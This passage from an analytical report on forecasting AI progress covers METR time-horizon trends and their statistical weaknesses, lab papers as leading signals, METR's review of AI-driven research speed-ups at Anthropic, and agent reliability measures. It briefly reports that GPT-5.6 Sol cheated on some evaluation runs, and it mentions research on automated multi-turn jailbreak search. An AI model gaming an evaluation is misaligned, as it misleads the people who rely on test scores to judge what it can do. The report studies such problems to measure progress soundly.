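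The 3.6-month figure is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR found in January for models since 2024, but it does not show that progress slowed during 2026. The original tasks gave 109 days (3.6 months) for the same period, so changing the tasks moved the doubling time by 20 days with no change in the models. The January and November figures differ by about as much.

### What the trend predicts

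GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on the January doubling times. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. Extending that horizon over the 283 days to Astra's release in September 2026 gives 14 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 24 hours with 131 days and 49 hours with 89 days. If Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours, the 89-day doubling time came closest. The check is rough because the two models' horizons come from different task sets and Astra's is a round number.

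The long-run trend underestimated progress in 2026. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, describes a forecast made just after Opus 4.5 had set the record. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026. The forecaster raised the median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by September Astra had reached roughly 40 hours, the forecast's 80th percentile, with almost four months left in the year.

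From a starting point of 16 hours, the longest horizon that TH1.1 could measure reliably, the two doubling times give these forecasts:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 | 51 hours | 29 hours |
| 12 | 161 hours | 53 hours |
| 18 | 512 hours | 95 hours |

The two forecasts for twelve months ahead are task lengths of about four working weeks and a little over one working week. If they started from Astra's 40 hours, they would be about ten and three working weeks.

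As with the ECI, uncertainty about the starting point at first matters more than uncertainty about the rate. METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If the true starting point were anywhere from 8 to 32 hours, the twelve-month forecast at the faster rate would run from 81 to 323 hours. That range is wider than the gap between the forecasts at the two rates.

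If METR's estimate is twice the true horizon, a forecast based on it will be early by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the current pace. The trend is therefore more useful for predicting roughly when models will reach a given horizon than for predicting the horizon on a given date.

### Too few long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have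 been a statistical artefact.

A handful of tasks can move the central estimate too. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from five long machine-learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half of its runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR thinks this is because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation, which these tasks involve, rather than because of contamination. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A difference between two developers' horizons may therefore reflect how well each model suits a few tasks.

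### The curve and the human times

The logistic curve also causes problems for very short tasks, where it predicts almost certain success but models occasionally fail. These failures are very unlikely under a steep curve, so the fitted curve becomes shallower to accommodate them. This lowers the task length at which predicted success is 80% and raises the length at which it is 50%. With no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little evidence to constrain the long end of the curve.

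METR demonstrated the problem by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Across recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR tested the curves on task families it had left out of the fit, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. That month METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation that had made the curves too shallow and inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

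The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The problem probably remains in the new task set, where, according to Faisal, most of the human times are estimates.

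These errors affect the doubling time less. If every horizon were too long by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart would move up without becoming steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed far more. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages ignore, raised them by 28% to 47%.

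An error in measured task lengths can change the trend's slope only if the error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler describes one such possible error, which cannot be tested with the available data. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, the measured lengths of those tasks would be too short, and measured horizons would have grown more slowly than true ones.

The time scale itself may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are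 tenfold increases.

Frontier models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had one of 60 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 includes part of that stretch and may exaggerate how fast horizons will grow from here. Judging by later models, any exaggeration is probably modest. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months. That estimate uses only two models, each with a wide uncertainty interval.

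### Cheating and ceilings

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures may understate what the model can do, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, equivalent to over sixteen months of progress at the November rate. No choice of curve in METR's March note made nearly as much difference.

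A ceiling on task length can distort an estimate just as badly. In September 2026 researchers estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra when it answered without writing out its reasoning first. This measure differs from METR's main horizon and is much shorter, but both are derived from a logistic curve. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. With so few failures on longer tasks, the fitted curve was very shallow. It gave a horizon of 150 minutes, with a 95% interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

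The researchers then added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimated horizon fell from 150 minutes to about 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave about 9 minutes, although Astra's answers were the same in all three calculations.

The assumption of total failure is debatable, since Astra might solve a fair share of two-hour tasks without written reasoning. If so, the lower estimate is too low. But the original estimate also assumed that success would decline as gently on long tasks as it had on short ones. Only real tasks that the model sometimes fails can show which assumption is closer to the truth. METR's 16-hour warning reflects a shortage of such tasks, which TH2 should ease as long as frontier models keep failing some of the longest tasks.

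### Tasks that need judgment

All of these horizons come from tasks with a clear measure of success. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different task lengths. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

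The November update included some open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. METR asked models to design evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, suggests a reason. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

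Models are improving at this kind of work too. On the evaluation-design task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". But two ratings in words don't give a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Forecasters who apply the 3.6-month rate to research as a whole assume that judgment improves as fast as coding. Task lengths measured inside companies, on which Naam bases his criticism, give reason to doubt that assumption.

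### Will the faster rate last?

After METR published TH1.1, some forecasters argued that the faster rate was temporary because it came from developers rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, which had started as a small part of the total. If, for example, reinforcement learning used 1% of a developer's training compute and grew fortyfold a year while the total grew fourfold, its share would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than the total. Progress would slow well before that point, and these forecasters expected doubling times to return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027.

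The results since then do not show such a slowdown. If the horizon had returned to doubling every seven months straight after Opus 4.5, it would have been about 14 hours when Astra was released, but the reported horizon was a working week. However, a doubling time fitted to several years of models would respond only slowly to a change in the last few months. The forecasters also allowed until 2027 for the return to seven months, so the evidence so far counts only against an early slowdown.

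METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that using AI in research can speed up progress, which the argument does not account for. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration there to this use, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computation had not caused it. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It cautioned that the index behind the estimate uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

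The case for acceleration is weaker if you can see only public models. Zvi says those models can validly be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the unreleased models rule this reading out. The distinction matters for extrapolation because a single jump raises a forecast's starting point without changing the doubling time.

Pre-training may also be contributing again. OpenAI has published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and have improved strongly since GPT-5.3. The flat period supports the claim that progress until late 2025 came mostly from post-training, including reinforcement learning. The later improvement means that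 if reinforcement learning slows, overall progress need not slow as much. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on only a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the pattern may come from how perplexity was measured.

Forecasters may not learn for some time whether the faster rate has ended. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would grow to about 127 hours by March 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to about 72 hours if it doubled every seven. These projections differ by less than a factor of two, so METR's usual interval around a single model could include both. By September 2027 they would be about 400 and 130 hours, which should be far enough apart to tell which rate was right. But to measure a 400-hour horizon properly, METR would need tasks of that length, and timing three people on one of them would take 1,200 hours of skilled work.

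## What do laboratories' publications reveal about their next models?

Trends in scores and task lengths can only be extrapolated from what existing models have done. Forecasters could use research papers to anticipate changes that those trends don't show, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. When a laboratory publishes a method or builds a benchmark, they would infer that its researchers are working on some ability and that this ability will appear in a later model.

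### From process supervision to o1

On 31 May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which compares two ways to train reward models, the models that score other models' answers. Outcome supervision trains a reward model only on whether a solution's final answer was right. In process supervision, people mark each step of the solution, and the reward model learns to spot where the reasoning goes wrong. OpenAI collected about 800,000 of these marks. A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each of a set of competition problems, and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems with process supervision and 72% with outcome supervision.

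About fifteen months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 and reported that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time per answer. OpenAI lists Hunter Lightman and Karl Cobbe, the 2023 paper's first and last authors, as contributors to o1.

Someone who read the paper in 2023 could reasonably have predicted that OpenAI's models would get much better at multi-step mathematics. The paper gave no hint of when this would happen, and the method would have been harder to predict. In the paper, the reward model only chose among finished solutions and did not train the model that wrote them. When OpenAI released o1, it did not say whether its training had rewarded individual steps. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models without success in its work on its own reasoning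 model, R1, which learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. The 2023 paper may therefore have pointed to the wrong method.

People remember this paper because o1 succeeded. A fair test would include all the papers and what followed each one. In the same month, OpenAI also published Shap-E, which generates three-dimensional objects from text, and a method that uses GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in the older GPT-2 respond to. Neither had led to a visible new ability in OpenAI's main models by the time o1 came out. That makes one success in three, but three papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and a forecaster might exclude the neuron paper because it was meant to help people understand models.

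A full count would almost certainly give a much lower rate. Suppose a laboratory publishes 300 papers in a year and six of them lead to abilities that users notice in the next generation of models. A paper picked at random has a 2% chance of being one of the six. Suppose also that those six are ten times as likely as the others to have several follow-ups by the same team. A paper with several such follow-ups still has only about a 17% chance of being one of the six.

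New benchmarks can be a more direct sign, since a developer usually builds one to measure something it is trying to improve. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved 33% of it, and in December announced that its o3 model had solved 72%. But a benchmark can also come after the model. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts on the web, two months after launching Deep Research, which scored highest on it.

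### Measuring publication trends and delays

The simplest way to track research is to count papers by topic. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 43,000 machine-learning papers into 52 overlapping topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, using fixed names and keywords. Fixed keywords keep the monthly counts comparable, but they miss any topic that has no name yet, such as "reasoning models" in May 2023.

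A paper's author list shows which laboratory did the work and whether the same people keep returning to the topic, as Lightman and Cobbe did. Citations show which papers other researchers find useful, but they take months or years to build up, which is slow for forecasting the next release. They also measure a paper's influence outside the laboratory more than its use inside.

No study seems to measure well how long published methods take to reach frontier models. It would need the date on which a developer first used each method, and developers say little about how they train their models. Outsiders see only the dates of publication and release:

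warning time = (discovery to release) − (discovery to publication)

The warning time for o1 was about fifteen months. If OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper by six months, the warning time would have been nine months. The same delay would leave no warning for a method that reaches a product within six months of its discovery.

### Withheld papers

Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers often also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of them said, "I cannot imagine us putting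 out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors built on it.

DeepMind blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A forecaster who relies on the published papers will therefore see too few unfavourable results as well as too few new methods.

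According to Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules spared researchers wasted effort by letting them know early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because withholding only the papers most relevant to its next model would remove most of what outsiders could learn about that model but hardly change the total. Counts of the leading laboratories' papers in 2025 and 2026 therefore would not show how much they are holding back, since nobody outside knows how many papers they could have published.

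A sudden halt in a laboratory's publications on a topic might be informative. If the laboratory keeps its specialists, it may have decided that the topic is commercially important, or it may have given up on the topic and moved them to other work, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### Testing predictions made from the literature

Li and colleagues tested whether language models can predict research from earlier papers. Their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, has 624 episodes, one for each of 52 topics at each of twelve monthly cutoff dates from July 2024 to June 2025. In each episode, a model proposes five research ideas based on the topic's papers up to the cutoff. The benchmark compares these ideas with papers submitted between the cutoff and the end of the third month after it.

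For each idea, software finds the ten most similar later papers. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each paper up to three points for addressing the same problem, three for using the same method and three for matching the specific idea. To count as a match, a paper needs at least five of the six points for problem and method, and at least two of the three for the specific idea. Each paper can match only one idea.

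One forecast for October 2024 was an automated method that would search for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) and plan its tactics over several turns of conversation. In an earlier version of the evaluation, a paper whose system chose among seven known attacks counted as a match, but one whose system discovered its own strategies did not.

The results depended heavily on how the forecasting model received the literature:

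| Forecasting model | At least one match, from 20 recent abstracts | At least one match, from a one-paragraph summary | Share of all ideas matched, from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 53% | 17% |

Vagueness is one likely reason that Qwen2.5-14B outscored GPT-4.1, since it would be surprising if a small open model from 2024 understood the future of machine learning better. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how general the ideas were, on a scale from 0 to 12, without seeing the later papers. With the summary method, GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and Qwen2.5-14B's averaged 6.5. Across the models rated, the most general ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific 21%. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness, and Qwen still led under a stricter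 rule for matching.

The judging is uncertain too. In an earlier study for the same project, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 21 set-ups also don't include a naive forecast, such as repeating a topic's most common recent idea, so it is hard to say how much skill a 76% success rate represents. Even a perfect score would not be enough to forecast frontier models, because a match means only that someone published similar work, using a method that may not succeed and that laboratories may never use.

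In another experiment, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Unmodified frontier models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could search for related papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on past pairs of ideas and gave it the same search tool, and it was right for 77% of the test pairs. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. It also scored 64% on unpublished projects, whose results no model could have seen in training.

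That is an advantage over guessing, but a small one for anyone choosing among many ideas. If the best of eight ideas had to win three comparisons in a row, each with a 77% chance of a correct prediction, it would come out on top 46% of the time. At 64% per comparison, that falls to about 26%, against 12.5% by chance. An outsider also needs descriptions of the competing ideas, and a laboratory is least likely to publish the ideas that matter most for its next model.

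*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also finds that small models trained for the task can equal or beat frontier models. It covers only research on language processing and takes its outcomes from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results and has since closed. Neither experiment tests whether an idea that helps in an academic study still helps when a developer applies it to a model trained with far more compute.

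### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Laboratories' disclosures about their unreleased models are a more direct source. The most detailed example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Zvi, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. However, they could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, and Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

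The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025. It found that the company had made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Estimates of the speed-up vary with the models and the method:

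| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the document for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, in the document for Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |

Most METR staff on the project estimated a speed-up of about 2x for well-specified tasks, though they disagreed among themselves and would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. That range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects their doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

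Forecasters should not simply multiply Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year by 1.9, because that trend already includes scores up to June 2026, and in the backtest the public frontier had not doubled its pace since August 2025. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, so its models improved faster than the best models across all developers. The lower figure of 1.4, which includes other laboratories' models, fits this explanation.

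Timing may also matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data include three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. If the acceleration is mostly in these models, public scores will reflect it only after Anthropic releases them or their successors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises a less encouraging possibility for users of the index, that Anthropic works harder on its internal benchmarks than on the tests Epoch AI uses. Anthropic's own index would then rise faster than Epoch AI's for the same models.

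The choice between the two multipliers soon affects the forecast. For example, a developer that had been gaining 14 points a year before the change would gain about 13 points in the next six months at 1.9 times that rate, and about 10 at 1.4 times.

### Redactions and understatement

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. According to Zvi, the cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check its tentative finding that no major obstacle lies ahead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details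 were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

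The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic had chosen 2 as its early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Forecasters who had only the public version would have put Anthropic more clearly below the threshold than its own staff did.

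### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR estimates, though very uncertainly, that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about twelve times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because people answered quickly and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

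Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That conclusion depends on how strongly research output responds to the amount of code. In a simple economic model where output is proportional to (code)^a and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output if a is one third and multiplies it by 2.8 if a is one half. Nobody has measured a at Anthropic, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

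Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments still need computers and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, estimates that if AI made researchers work four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. METR's figure of about 1.7 would therefore require nearly a fourfold gain. In April, Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely and guessed the actual figure was about 1.55. Anthropic has trained several stronger models since then, which could explain part of the difference, but the two estimates would be hard to reconcile if they described the same month.

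The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts because it affects how long the faster pace will last. If AI assistance is responsible, each better model can speed up work on the next. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's large jump may have come from an unusually large model, in which case progress could slow again once compute returns to its earlier trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against that explanation for the year as a whole. Another one-off improvement, such as a better training method found in late 2025, could still be the cause.

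METR also lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical use, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

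## What do studies of agent reliability add to benchmark scores?

Studies of agent reliability measure how consistently an agent succeeds on the same task across repeated runs and small changes of conditions, which an average benchmark score doesn't show. An agent that scores 80% might fail on the same fifth of its tasks every time, in which case people can learn which ones to keep for themselves. Or it might have a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, in which case people have to check everything. The difference matters because AI speeds up research most when researchers can hand an agent a task and turn to something else.

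### Succeeding once or every time

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers at the software company Sierra introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

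pass^k = p^k

An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in eight runs, but it will solve it in all eight only about 17% of the time. Pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in k runs, which suits work such as coding with good tests, where a user can generate several answers and discard the failures. For work such as issuing refunds or deleting files, where one wrong action can cause damage, the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

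To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for each task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). Testers then average these estimates over the tasks. For example, if a task succeeds in eight of ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^2 is about 62%.

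The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance on every task. B leads by ten points on a single attempt. If each agent attempts every task five times, B solves nearly every task at least once. But B solves only 33% of tasks all five times, while A solves 70%.

Real agents fall between A and B. In the τ-bench paper, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but just under 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. GPT-5 always solved a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. However many times it repeats these tasks, its pass^k therefore cannot fall much below 33%, and its pass@k cannot rise much above 67%.

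Forecasters therefore cannot calculate pass^k from an average score, but either figure limits what the other can be. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of OpenAI's data analysis questions right on all five attempts, so its average score on a single attempt must be between 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, and 91%, if every question was equally hard.

### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord proposed a simple link between reliability and task length in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% time horizon, h, is the half-life:

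P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

horizon at success rate p = h × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

METR's measurements show a steeper drop from the 50% to the 80% horizon. The values below for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5 are METR's figures, as repeated by Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

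| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | about 4 h |

Differences between tasks can explain a drop like this even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Most early failures come from tasks with the one-hour half-life, and nearly all the long tasks it completes have the 100-hour half-life, so its hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer.

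The curve that METR fits also makes the drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon look steeper. With the largest corrections from METR's note on modelling choices, Claude Opus 4.6 would have horizons of 7.8 hours at 50% and 2 hours 20 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.30, close to the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. METR's data therefore don't rule out his model as a description of average success, but GPT-5's results do rule out its simplest version, in which all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

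Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models repeatedly look up numbers and add them to a running total. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. But accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it.

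Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which lowers the hazard. METR's tasks make this fairly easy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks penalize single mistakes, and that their environments seldom change unless the agent changes them. An agent that sends a wrong email to a customer cannot undo it, so a half-life measured on METR's tasks is probably too long for work where mistakes are irreversible.

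For many uses, an 80% success rate is too low. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data on the length of tasks that models can complete 95% or 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even for a single task, a tester would need 299 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

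Curves can't substitute for the missing data, because the estimate depends heavily on which curve is used. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under the constant-hazard model but about 19 seconds under METR's fitted curve.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated runs under identical conditions test only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues drew on the engineering of safety-critical systems to define twelve measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They group these under four headings:

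- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result on each run, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after someone rewords the instructions, a tool fails or the format of the data changes.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is whether it keeps to the rules it was given, and how much harm its failures do.

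The predictability of an agent's failures can matter as much as its success rate. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks but marks 25 tasks as doubtful, including 18 of the failures. If the user checks those 25, the other 75 contain only two failures, a rate of under 3%. If the agent reports the same confidence for all 100 tasks, the user has to check every one to find the same failures.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Newer models were clearly more accurate but only slightly more reliable. A forecaster who expected reliability to rise as much as benchmark scores would have overestimated how reliable the newer models were.

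How far reliability lags depends partly on the measure. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², because two failures count as agreement just as two successes do. This is 68% when p is 20%, 50% when p is 50%, and 68% again when p is 80%. An agent could therefore go from solving 20% of its tasks to solving 80% without becoming any more consistent by this measure, although users would find it more dependable. The study dates from February 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it cannot show whether the lag continued.

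### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

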